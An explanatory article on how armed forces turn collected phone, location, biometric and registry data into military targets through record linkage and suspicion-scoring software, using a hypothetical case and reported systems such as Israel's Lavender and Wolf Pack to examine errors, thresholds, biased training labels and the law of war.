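# Algorithmic Target Construction: How Collected Data Becomes a Military Target

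## What is algorithmic target construction?

Algorithmic target construction is the process by which armed forces collect data about people and places, use software to infer which of them they may attack, and use the result in deciding whether to strike. The phrase comes from *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a legal briefing on autonomous weapons for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, where it refers to turning people into targets through surveillance and profiling. Profiling here means categorizing people by information in a sensor or database to infer something it can't register directly, such as whether they belong to an armed group. This can be done without knowing their names. Brehm was writing about weapons that would do this on their own, but added that the risks of profiling are not limited to such weapons. Most of the systems that now automate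 parts of target selection only advise, as Sari observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and people still order the attack.

### Targets, nominations and the kill chain

The military uses the word "target" more broadly than everyday speech, where it means something that somebody has decided to hit. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as an entity or object that a force is considering for "possible engagement or other actions". The entity can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something with no physical form. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) adds that it must perform a function for the adversary. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, includes any area, structure, person or group on which a lethal or non-lethal capability could produce a physical or psychological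 effect. The United States has entered a formal reservation against so broad a definition. A person can therefore be a target long before anyone has decided to attack, and whether or not an attack would be lawful.

A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. In the US military, the commanders of the land, sea and air components nominate targets to the joint force commander. Software can now produce these proposals too.

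The process that leads from raw data to a strike has three stages. In collection, a force gathers data such as phone records, images and movements. In classification, software compares the data with a category, such as "member of an armed group" or "rocket launcher", and produces a match, a score or an alert. Engagement begins when that output becomes a nomination, and includes approval, the choice of weapon and the attack itself.

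The kill chain is an older military way of dividing up the same work. An earlier version ran from finding an enemy and fixing its location to fighting and finishing it. According to EBSCO's reference article *Kill chain*, General John Jumper proposed the present six steps for the US Air Force in the 1990s. The table compares the three stages with these six steps.

| Step | What the force does | Stage |
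|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects a possible target and nominates it for a closer look | Collection, then classification |
| Fix | Confirms what it is and exactly where it is | Classification, with more collection |
| Track | Keeps it under observation | Collection |
| Target | Chooses a weapon, checks restrictions, estimates harm to civilians, obtains approval | Engagement |
| Engage | Orders and carries out the attack | Engagement |
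| Assess | Examines the result and recommends whether to strike again | Collection |

The fit is rough because collection never really stops. Sensors keep recording a person after the nomination, and pictures of the wreckage go back into the files. The chain can also run partly in reverse, with stored data about one target leading to another. The U.S. Air Force describes analysts who, once a target has proved valid, search recorded data to trace where it came from and may find a base camp.

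The Joint Chiefs of Staff also note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely mostly on intelligence and surveillance, while the "target" and "engage" steps involve most of the decision-making. The inference that somebody is a fighter is made largely during the first group of steps, so the person already has that label when the "target" step begins.

### One man's path

Suppose a man named Samir repairs phones in a town controlled by an armed group, and an enemy air force is watching the town. During collection, the air force's intelligence service obtains the local phone network's records and drone footage of his van outside his shop. The records show that Samir uses several SIM cards, exchanges calls with about two hundred numbers and often drives to three nearby villages.

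For classification, analysts have given a computer model the records of men they believe to be members of the group. The model has learned to associate membership with changing SIM cards often, calling other members and travelling after dark. Samir does all three. The software gives him a suspicion score of 83 out of 100, which measures how closely his data resemble theirs. Because this is above the threshold of 80 that an officer set some weeks ago, Samir's phone number, photograph and address appear on a list of nominations.

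Engagement starts when an analyst reads a summary on a screen, checks that the phone belongs to a man, and notices calls to a known commander. A planner estimates how many other people live in the house. A more senior officer approves the strike, and that evening a drone crew follows the phone home and fires.

Samir may have been carrying messages for the group, or he may only have repaired its members' phones. The call records would look much the same in either case, and nobody in the chain had to lie or break a procedure for the strike to go ahead.

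### Why "construction" is the right word

The U.S. Air Force distinguishes what a target is, which sensors can often detect, from what it does for the enemy. A target's function is hard to discern because observers mostly cannot see it directly, and inferring it can involve "speculation" as well as deduction and induction. Observers can recognize a tank by its shape, but they have to construct the conclusion that someone belongs to an armed group from other facts, which involves choices.

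People chose the category, the data and the cut-off that made Samir a target. If the analysts had asked for "armed members" and left out couriers and helpers, they would have given the model examples of different men with different habits. Somebody chose to use phone records, which the intelligence service happened to have, and not the repair shop's order book, which would have explained the SIM cards. An officer chose the cut-off, and a threshold of 85 would have excluded Samir without any change in him.

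Brehm emphasizes the cut-off because matching by probability requires someone to decide first how much error to tolerate. A commander who orders shelling with unguided artillery must take its inaccuracy into account in that particular attack, but the person who sets a cut-off accepts, before any attack is being considered, that some of the people marked will be the wrong ones.

Militaries constructed targets long before they used software. Intelligence officers have always inferred who the enemy is from scraps of information, and Sari describes ordinary target selection, with or without computers, as the repeated narrowing of a pool of candidates. In a NATO operation, the alliance's political council first decides which kinds of target may be considered, and military planners, intelligence staff and lawyers then apply their own filters. Calling a target constructed does not imply that it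 is fabricated, since it may be a real fighter. Software extends the reach of each choice, because one definition, one dataset and one threshold apply to everyone whose records are in the system, and the people who set them may never look at an individual case.

The effects of these choices also accumulate from one algorithm to the next. In an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf described several kinds of algorithm chained together, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI. In Samir's case, one program might link the SIM cards to a single man and another might recognise the van. The scoring model would then use both results as if they were facts.

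### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the public argument about AI in war concerns autonomous weapons, a subject that overlaps with algorithmic target construction but is not the same. The US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test. A decision-support system sorts, ranks or recommends. It has no physical effect of its own, and a person makes at least one decision before its output leads to an attack. The difference matters legally because, as Sari explains, an autonomous weapon falls under the rules on weapons.

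It is a poor guide to how much software contributes to a death, though. A person approved the strike that killed Samir, but software had already selected the few names, out of a whole town, that the person saw. A heat-seeking missile steers itself to an aircraft that a pilot has picked out, without profiling anyone. Even a fully autonomous gun may work without profiling people. The American Phalanx, in service on warships since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input during the engagement. Forces have used such guns mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent.

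Real systems often fall between these examples. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, complain that critics lump very different machines together. One hard case from their survey is "last mile" guidance. Suppose a drone pilot picks out an armoured vehicle on a video feed, jamming cuts the radio link, and software steers the drone over the final stretch. The pilot saw the vehicle and chose it, so the software has not constructed a target. In US terminology, the weapon is semi-autonomous. But if the software loses that vehicle and locks on to a similar one nearby, it has classified and selected the second vehicle by itself.

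Whether a data platform is part of target construction depends on how people use its output, which cannot be determined from the product description alone. Wood and colleagues report a claim by Palantir, an American software company, that its MetaConstellation platform merges data from satellites, radars and other sources and can automatically notify users when the data match a rule they have written. For example, a rule might flag any van that stops at a certain depot after dark, without the platform recommending an attack. The alert would serve only as a warning if officers used it to reroute a convoy, but it would serve to classify the driver if they used it to open a target file on that person.

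Brehm worried about an autonomous weapon carrying a profile derived from people's patterns of life, that is, from records of their routine movements, contacts and activity. Such a weapon would combine target construction with autonomy. Sari expects autonomous weapons to perform only the late parts of the work for the foreseeable future, such as comparing what their sensors detect with a ready-made profile, because a weapon in the field has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. If so, most of the construction would still happen earlier and elsewhere, when somebody wrote the profile.

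David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose, an American military news site, that the critical question is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. This distinction works well enough for sorting systems but is too coarse to show who decides, because support comes in degrees. Sari notes that some automated processes leave people a real decision, while others may reduce their role to confirmation. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), international talks concentrated on autonomous weapons for a decade and did not widen to AI in targeting and intelligence analysis until 2023.

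Three rules of the law of war bind the attacker whether the software recommends a target or fires on it. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful.

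Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verifying the target has to come before assessing proportionality, as Sari points out. If Samir only repaired phones, the planner who counted the other people in the house was weighing their lives against a military advantage that did not exist.

### From named people to whole populations

Modern attacks on individuals began with people the attacker could already name but still had to find. In November 2002, for example, a CIA drone in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the United States suspected of taking part in the bombing of the warship USS Cole.

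From about 2008, according to American press reports, the CIA also fired on men in Pakistan's tribal areas without knowing who they were. These "signature strikes" targeted unnamed people whose behaviour or other observable traits fitted a pattern that the attacker associated with militants. Brehm records legal objections to the categories themselves and the complaint that the patterns put men of a certain age and religion, in certain places, at disproportionate risk. A signature strike doesn't need machine learning, because people can write the pattern and watch the video. But it selects people by their behaviour instead of their identity, and software can search for behaviour on a much larger scale.

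Police had already searched a population in this way, though not to kill anyone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police ran an automated search for terrorist "sleepers" using criteria such as age, sex, faith, country of birth and enrolment in education. Brehm reports that the search affected between 200,000 and 300,000 people, and that in 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a general terrorist threat could not justify it.

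People wrote the criteria for that search. Machine learning removes the need to write them, because a model identifies the features that the records of known fighters have in common and then scores everyone else by how closely their records match. The best-known reported case is Lavender, an Israeli system. According to unnamed intelligence officers quoted by the magazine +972 in 2024, it rated most of Gaza's population this way; the Israeli military calls it a database for cross-checking intelligence. Such a search requires records on nearly everyone, including the great majority who have no part in the fighting.

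## What data is collected, and how is it tied to a person?

Many of the records used to search a whole population exist for other reasons. Phone companies log calls to bill for them, governments register births and addresses, and soldiers photograph the people who come through a gate. Israeli intelligence officers quoted in The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024) said that before October 2023 their side drew on tapped phone lines, the interrogation of prisoners, drone footage, private social media accounts and hacked telecommunications systems in Gaza. None of these sources reliably provides a person's name, face, phone and address together. Analysts or software have to join the records, and they can link records that belong to different people even when every record is accurate.

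### Calls and messages

A call record lists the two numbers, the time, the length of the call and usually the tower that carried it. The phone company's equipment creates the record automatically, and an intelligence service can obtain it by legal order, by agreement or by breaking into the network. The record establishes that two SIM cards were in contact, but not who held the phones or what they talked about, which was the problem with Samir's calls to the commander. Interception adds the conversation. A listener who knows the voice may be able to identify the speaker, though what the speaker meant can still be unclear.

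Storage space used to limit how many people's calls an intelligence service could keep. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, describes how Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, got around that limit. The investigation is based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of leaked Microsoft documents. The unit had been keeping the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it defined as suspects on its own servers. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit set up a separate area in Azure, the company's cloud service. The unit began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank there.

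Several sources described the ambition as "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units buy Azure services, so the figure doesn't show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the call archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

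Microsoft had already announced, after an earlier review, that it had no evidence of the military using Azure to harm people in Gaza. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, that review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. Microsoft told the reporters that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. Six weeks later the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned. Its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation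 and Follow Up*, left the factual findings unchanged and noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other cloud and AI services, including translation.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement, sent after the article appeared, that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. They don't show what the files contained, because the investigators reviewed only Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's content. The claim that recorded calls helped to plan strikes still depends on the three unnamed sources.

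### Where a phone is

A switched-on phone stays in contact with nearby cell towers, so the network can always estimate its position. The crudest estimate is the area one antenna covers, which may be a few streets in a city or several kilometres of countryside. Triangulation narrows this by comparing the signal at several towers. The network can convert the signal's delay into a distance, but it measures the delay in steps, and in the older GSM standard each step corresponds to about 550 metres. Buildings also reflect the signal, which makes a phone appear farther from the tower than it is.

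Suppose the network places Samir's phone within 300 metres of a point. That circle covers about 0.28 square kilometres, so in a town with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 2,800 people live inside it. A 50-metre radius would still contain about 80 people, probably in several buildings. GPS, which a service can read by getting into the handset, is often accurate to a few metres under open sky. It is less accurate indoors and can't reliably distinguish one flat from the one next door or upstairs.

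These methods locate a phone, which someone other than the intended person may be carrying. Human Rights Watch concludes that neither method is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. It also concludes that a phone is an unreliable proxy for a person, because people in war zones may change numbers and devices in an emergency. The group confirmed that the Israeli military nonetheless has a tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", that alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place.

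Rough positions are more useful for estimating how many people remain in a neighbourhood. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south, and its military followed the movement on a map divided into 620 blocks. Officers showed the map to journalists at the southern command in Beersheba. Its colours showed how much of each block's population had left, based on cell-tower triangulation and other surveillance data. The system reportedly tracked more than a million phones. The officers said the information helped determine what the military could do in an area and which weapons it could use.

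In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appears to be operational data from this system in the source code of the military's public evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data covered the 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, information on civilian movements and Israeli troops, a running count of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop data matched the Israeli advance as of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it, though the data resembled press descriptions of the map.

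Such a map can miss people whose phones are disconnected. Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, the only power station had run out of fuel, and bombing had damaged the phone network. A family with a dead battery can look the same as a family that has fled. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that few or no civilians remained in an area and that they could therefore attack it. This error could kill people even if none of them had a suspicion score.

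### Fingerprints, irises and faces

Biometrics are measurements of the body, so they can't be lent to someone else as a phone can. Fingerprint and iris scanners normally need the person close by, which a force can arrange at a checkpoint or a prison. A camera can capture a face from a distance without the person's knowledge. For this reason, *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) describes facial recognition as often the most practical of the main biometrics, although it is the least accurate. The software finds a face in a picture, converts its features into a mathematical "faceprint" and compares that with the faceprints in a database. It can succeed more than 99% of the time with photographs taken for the purpose, but the error rate can reach 20% or more with poor images, such as those taken in motion.

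The operator also chooses how close a match has to be. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 533 members of the US Congress, the software wrongly matched 28 of them with police photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the test had used a confidence threshold of 80%, and that the company recommended 95% for police work. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people sought. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on the threshold that any military uses on the battlefield.

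A larger database also makes a false match more likely. Checking that a man is the person named on his papers takes one comparison, while searching for him on a watchlist of 10,000 people takes 10,000 comparisons, each with a small chance of a false match. If that chance were one in 100,000, a passer-by who wasn't on the list would match somebody on it nearly 10% of the time.

Israel introduced facial recognition in Gaza in late 2023 to search for hostages, then widened the search to anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers set up cameras at checkpoints on the roads people were using to flee. Unnamed Israeli officers told The New York Times that software from Corsight, an Israeli company, worked poorly with grainy footage and hidden faces, and that the technology sometimes flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. To supplement Corsight's software, officers uploaded a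 database of known people to Google Photos and used its photo search. A military spokesman declined to discuss the programme.

On 19 November 2023, the poet Mosab Abu Toha passed through one of these checkpoints with his family on the way to Egypt. Soldiers called him out of the crowd and half an hour later addressed him by his full legal name, although he says he had shown no identification. The software had identified him correctly, but someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, and the intelligence officers said that nothing specific in his file explained the connection. Abu Toha, who denies any tie to Hamas, says that he was beaten and interrogated for two days and that soldiers called it a "mistake" when they released him. The military said at the time that it had intelligence about "interactions" between several civilians and terror organisations.

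Facial recognition can establish who someone is but not whether that person is a civilian or a fighter, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* points out, so a better camera would not have helped Abu Toha. His case ended in detention. Rosenzweig and Pacholska, writing in early 2025, found that little was known about any use of facial recognition to select people for attack.

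### Pictures from above

Drones and satellites record what things look like and where they are. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so Samir's van would be roughly fifteen pixels long and six wide, and Samir himself would fill one or two. A satellite soon passes out of range, while a drone can circle for hours and film in more detail. Neither can show why the van stopped at a particular house. Imagery is most useful for recognising objects such as tanks.

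Ukraine has built a large archive of that kind. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes 5 million images from military missions, labelled to identify objects such as tanks, artillery, air defence systems, drones and groups of enemy infantry. Most of the material comes from DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Ukrainian developers can train their own models on the archive through the Avengers Labs platform, and software trained on it already analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month inside DELTA. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, specialises in detecting and intercepting aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, and more than 100 companies can use it. All these figures come from the ministry itself.

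Footage that a crew shot to find one tank helps software find others later. The archive's labels name kinds of object, whereas the Israeli collections identify individuals. "Enemy infantry" is the hardest label to apply, because a frame of armed men at the edge of a wood may not show which army they belong to or whether they are trying to surrender.

### Registers and social media

A population register holds names, birth dates, relatives and addresses. It is only as current as its last update, so a registered address is little help in finding a family that has fled its home. Social media adds friendships, photographs and group memberships, which an intelligence service can copy from public pages or take from private accounts.

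These connections are harder to interpret. In a 2021 book that Human Rights Watch examined, Sariel described features that could raise suspicion of a person, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Someone could share a neighbourhood group about water deliveries with a suspected militant, and a family that keeps moving to escape the bombing would also show one of these features.

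### Joining the records

Record linkage joins entries in separate datasets that seem to concern the same person. This is simple if both entries contain the same identity number. Otherwise, an analyst or a program compares names, ages and addresses, giving more weight to matches that are less likely to occur by chance.

Suppose that two records of the same man agree on his surname 95% of the time, allowing for misspellings. If one local person in a thousand has that surname, agreement multiplies the odds that the records describe the same man by 950 (0.95 divided by 0.001). If a fifth of the neighbourhood has it because they belong to the same extended family, agreement multiplies the odds by less than five.

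Phone data needs another link to a person, because the network identifies only equipment. The SIM card has one number and the handset has another, and either can change hands without the other. If Samir tests his customers' SIM cards in a handset on his workbench, the network logs dozens of cards in one device, and a program that treats each handset as having a single user will attribute them all to him. That alone could explain the apparent habit of changing SIM cards that raised his score.

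A shared phone causes a similar error, since the whole household's calls are attributed to one member. Someone who buys a used handset may be linked to the previous owner's contacts and fall under the same suspicion. If two brothers swap SIM cards, each one's movements are recorded in the other's file until somebody notices. These errors also accumulate. If the link from phone to name is right 95% of the time, the link from name to face 95%, and the address 90%, then all three are right in only about 81% of files, assuming the errors are independent.

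Israel's Wolf Pack database in the West Bank is one such joined file. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), which draws on testimony from former soldiers, describes it as holding Palestinians' names, homes, relatives, photographs, permits and number plates, and recording whether they are wanted by the authorities. Soldiers who stopped someone used to telephone an operator, who looked up the file. They can now scan the person's face with a phone app called Blue Wolf and see the information at once.

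At checkpoints in Hebron, a system called Red Wolf scans faces and shows green, yellow or red to guide soldiers on whether to let a person pass, question them or arrest them, according to Amnesty findings reported by Jordan News. If the system doesn't recognise a face, soldiers add the person's details by hand. If they attach the wrong name, later scans could repeat the mistake while appearing precise. The military responded to the Amnesty report by saying that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

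### Data put to a new use

A former soldier told Amnesty that Wolf Pack includes information of the kind gathered by the Civil Administration, the Israeli body that handles permits in the West Bank. The Israel Security Agency, which helps decide whom to arrest, has access to the same files, so information from a permit application can inform a decision to arrest someone. Human Rights Watch concludes that the military's targeting tools in Gaza apparently rely on surveillance of all residents, including data from before the war.

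Rosenzweig and Pacholska write that American forces in Afghanistan first used biometrics on a large scale to protect themselves, and that militaries now also use them offensively. Privacy International, a campaign group, says the US programme in Iraq and Afghanistan was meant to distinguish insurgents and terrorists from local civilians. It criticises the Department of Defense for starting the programme without assessing its effect on human rights.

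The main portable scanner, the HIIDE, was about the size of a large camera. It captured fingerprints, irises and faces and compared them with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. Security Magazine reported that the military had deployed almost 7,000 of the scanners in the two countries. A central database, created in 2004 and compatible with the FBI's, supported them. With such a system, investigators far away could search a labourer's scan years after it was used to decide whether he or she could enter a base.

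Privacy International wrote in 2021 that it was unclear where the US programme's data was held or how it was being used. When the Afghan government fell that August, Western donors left behind other systems for digital identity and payroll, which contained iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, occupations, home addresses and the names of relatives. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* reports that the Taliban now control these systems and may already have used the data against perceived opponents in some cases.

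Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* calls the Taliban's access to the biometric data "far from clear". A year after the takeover, Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reported that tens of thousands of Afghans, including former judges and police officers, were still in hiding and afraid that the data would give them away. The old government's enemies would also want the records it kept to pay its staff, because they list everyone who worked for it, with their addresses.

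### Whom to watch, what to keep and whom to label

According to +972 Magazine, Sariel became interested in watching everyone in 2015, when Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, so a list of existing suspects would not have included them. An officer who served under Sariel described the solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". The strongest argument for mass collection is that it covers people who are not yet suspects, but that doesn't mean the extra data can distinguish a future attacker from a teenager who is merely angry.

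Suspicion sometimes has little to do with who is recorded. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that Blue Wolf ranked units by how many Palestinian faces they recorded, and that commanders gave prizes to the top units. The highest scores were above 1,000 a week, they said.

Storing everyone's calls also lets officers choose a person first and look for a reason afterwards, whereas a unit that can store only suspects' calls needs a reason to put someone on the list before it starts recording. An intelligence officer who had recently served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that when there wasn't a good enough reason to arrest someone, the stored calls were where "they find the excuse".

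Somebody also has to decide who counts as a known fighter. In Gaza, Israeli interrogators asked prisoners to name people from their communities whom they believed to be in Hamas, and a prisoner under pressure may name a rival or be wrong. The Lieber Institute cites reports that the definition of a Hamas operative widened to include police and civil defence workers. Human Rights Watch raises a similar concern about the West Bank, where the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups". Such a label also affects other people, because software can use the labelled person's records as an example of what a fighter looks like.

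## How does software turn a person's behaviour into a suspicion score?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. To build one, engineers start with examples whose categories, or labels, they think they already know, such as the phone records of men whom intelligence officers have identified as fighters. They then reduce each person's records to features, which are numbers or yes-or-no answers that a program can compare across people. One feature might be the number of SIM cards someone used in six months, and another the share of their calls that went to known members of an armed group. During training, the program adjusts the weight of each feature until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The resulting model can then score people who were not among the examples.

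Samir's score of 83 could come from logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model that adds up points. Suppose everyone starts at −4, because most people aren't members. The trained model adds 1.9 for frequent changes of SIM card, 2.2 for calls to known members and 1.5 for travel after dark, so Samir's total is 1.6. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. It converts 1.6 into 0.83, or a score of 83. If an analyst noticed that the SIM cards belonged to customers and corrected the record, Samir's total would drop to −0.3 and his score to 43. If he had stayed at home in the evenings, he would have scored 52 even with the SIM card mistake.

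The scores become a list only when someone picks a threshold. Depending on that threshold, the same model run on the same town can produce ten names or a thousand.

### Learning without examples of civilians

An ordinary classifier needs examples of both categories, in this case fighters and civilians. An army has files on suspected fighters but rarely a file of confirmed civilians, and the people it has no file on could be either. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same problem in biology, using a database of more than 4,000 proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. Biologists have no matching list of proteins that don't do this. They have only all other proteins, and some of those belong in the database but haven't been added yet. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on known members of a category and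 unlabelled cases, without assuming that the unlabelled cases are non-members.

Human Rights Watch infers that the Israeli military uses this method to score people in Gaza. Its evidence is a February 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

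In the standard version, engineers train an ordinary model to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones. For a person with features x, the model estimates P(labelled|x), the probability that someone with those features is already on the list. The officer wants a different number, P(member|x). To be on the list, a person must be a member and the intelligence service must also have identified them. If c is the share of all members it has identified, then P(labelled|x) = P(member|x) × c. Dividing both sides by c gives the correction:

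P(member|x) = P(labelled|x) / c

Suppose 1,000 people have identical records and 200 of them are on the list. Each person's raw score is 0.2. If the service has identified half of all members, those 200 represent 400 members, and the corrected score is 0.4. If it has identified only a quarter, they represent 800, and the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the other 800 people become possible targets depends on a guess about c, the share of members the service has identified.

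An army could estimate c by dividing the number of names it has by the supposed size of the organisation. According to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. With a list of, say, 10,000 names, c would be 0.40 using the lower estimate and 0.33 using the higher one, so a raw score of 0.2 would become 0.5 or 0.6. Elkan and Noto instead estimate c from the data, by setting aside some labelled examples and averaging the model's raw scores for them. In a simulation with only 20 such examples, this gave 0.193, when the true value was 0.2.

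### When the known members are not typical

That estimate was good because the simulation met the method's main assumption, that every member has the same chance of being on the list of labelled examples, whatever their habits. Real lists seldom meet this assumption. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most data of this kind is biased, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

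This is a likely problem in Gaza. A senior Israeli officer, identified only as B., said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. If so, the men already on file would have been disproportionately senior or conspicuous, while the new system had to find junior ones.

A made-up group of 10,000 shows what could go wrong. It has 1,000 organisers, who are always on the phone, and 9,000 ordinary members, who aren't. The intelligence service has identified 800 of the organisers and 1,800 of the others, so c is 0.26. Now take two sets of 200 people from the general population:

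| | Heavy phone users | People with ordinary members' habits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members | 50 organisers | 100 ordinary members |
| Members already identified | 40 | 20 |
| Raw score | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Corrected score | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| True share of members | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.5 marks all the heavy phone users, three quarters of whom are civilians, and none of the second set, half of whom are members. The scores also rank the two groups in the wrong order, since the second has the larger share of members. Elkan and Noto point out that c can't change the ranking, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. An officer who only wanted the thousand highest scores could therefore ignore c, but only if the list was a random sample.

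Statisticians have ways of reducing this bias. Bekker and colleagues build the labelling process into the model, and in their experiments this improved the classifiers even when they didn't know how the labelling had worked. Some assumption is still unavoidable because, as the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains, an unlabelled case may be a true negative or a positive that nobody selected, and the data alone don't show which. The more recent *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* still treats biased labels as a particularly challenging case.

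Human Rights Watch concludes that the technique relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a whole population, and that it is not adequate for identifying lawful targets. The first criticism is too sweeping, because the method can work well if its assumptions hold. But Elkan and Noto could test it on real data because researchers had checked the 4,906 unlabelled protein records in their experiment and found the 348 that belonged in the database. An army has no comparable way to find out which of two million unlabelled people are fighters.

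### The evidence on Lavender

Some of what is known about Israel's scoring of people comes from Israeli officers' own talks and writing. Yossi Sariel published his 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposed a "target machine" that would draw on pictures, phone data, social media connections and battlefield information. People would choose its first features, and the machine would later find others itself, eventually using "hundreds and thousands" of them. It could produce tens of thousands of targets, but people would still decide whether to attack. The suspicious features that reporters often cite, such as shared chat groups and frequent changes of phone, come from this book. The book doesn't mention Lavender, so the real system may or may not use them.

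The 2023 talk is better evidence because it concerned a system already in use. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham, describes footage and slides of the talk, which an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav" gave at Tel Aviv University. The slides show a system that rates Palestinians by how closely they resemble known Hamas operatives. The colonel said the military first used it in May 2021, when it helped to identify commanders of missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.

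Most of the claims about Lavender, including its name, come from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham. The Guardian received their accounts before publication, so its article does not independently confirm them. The officers said Lavender rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100. Four of the six said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. The military denies that such a kill list exists. It also told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture.

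The use of positive-unlabelled learning remains an inference, though a reasonable one. The published accounts partly describe whose records were used for training but, as the Guardian notes, don't specify which kinds of data Lavender was trained on or how it produces its ratings. It is also unclear what a rating means. Under Elkan and Noto's assumptions, a raw score estimates the chance that someone is on the list of known members, so it can't exceed c, the share of all members who are on that list. If the military had identified 30% of members, nobody's raw score could be above 0.3. A scale running to 100 would therefore have to come from a correction, from ranking people or from some other method, so a rating of 90 need not mean a 90% chance of being a militant.

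### What sets the length of the list

According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army in earlier wars used the term "human target" for senior operatives whom it could bomb in their homes. A list had a few dozen names, and officers could investigate each one by hand. After 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to every operative in Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. That decision made the list hundreds of times longer before Lavender had scored anyone, and the sources said this was why the army turned to automation.

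The training labels then determined which behaviour would raise a person's score. A source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants, and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A rescue worker might take calls at night, speak often to the police and drive towards buildings that have just been bombed. If the training data label such people as operatives, the model learns to associate these habits with operatives, and may also give a higher score to an ambulance driver or an electrician who repairs damaged lines.

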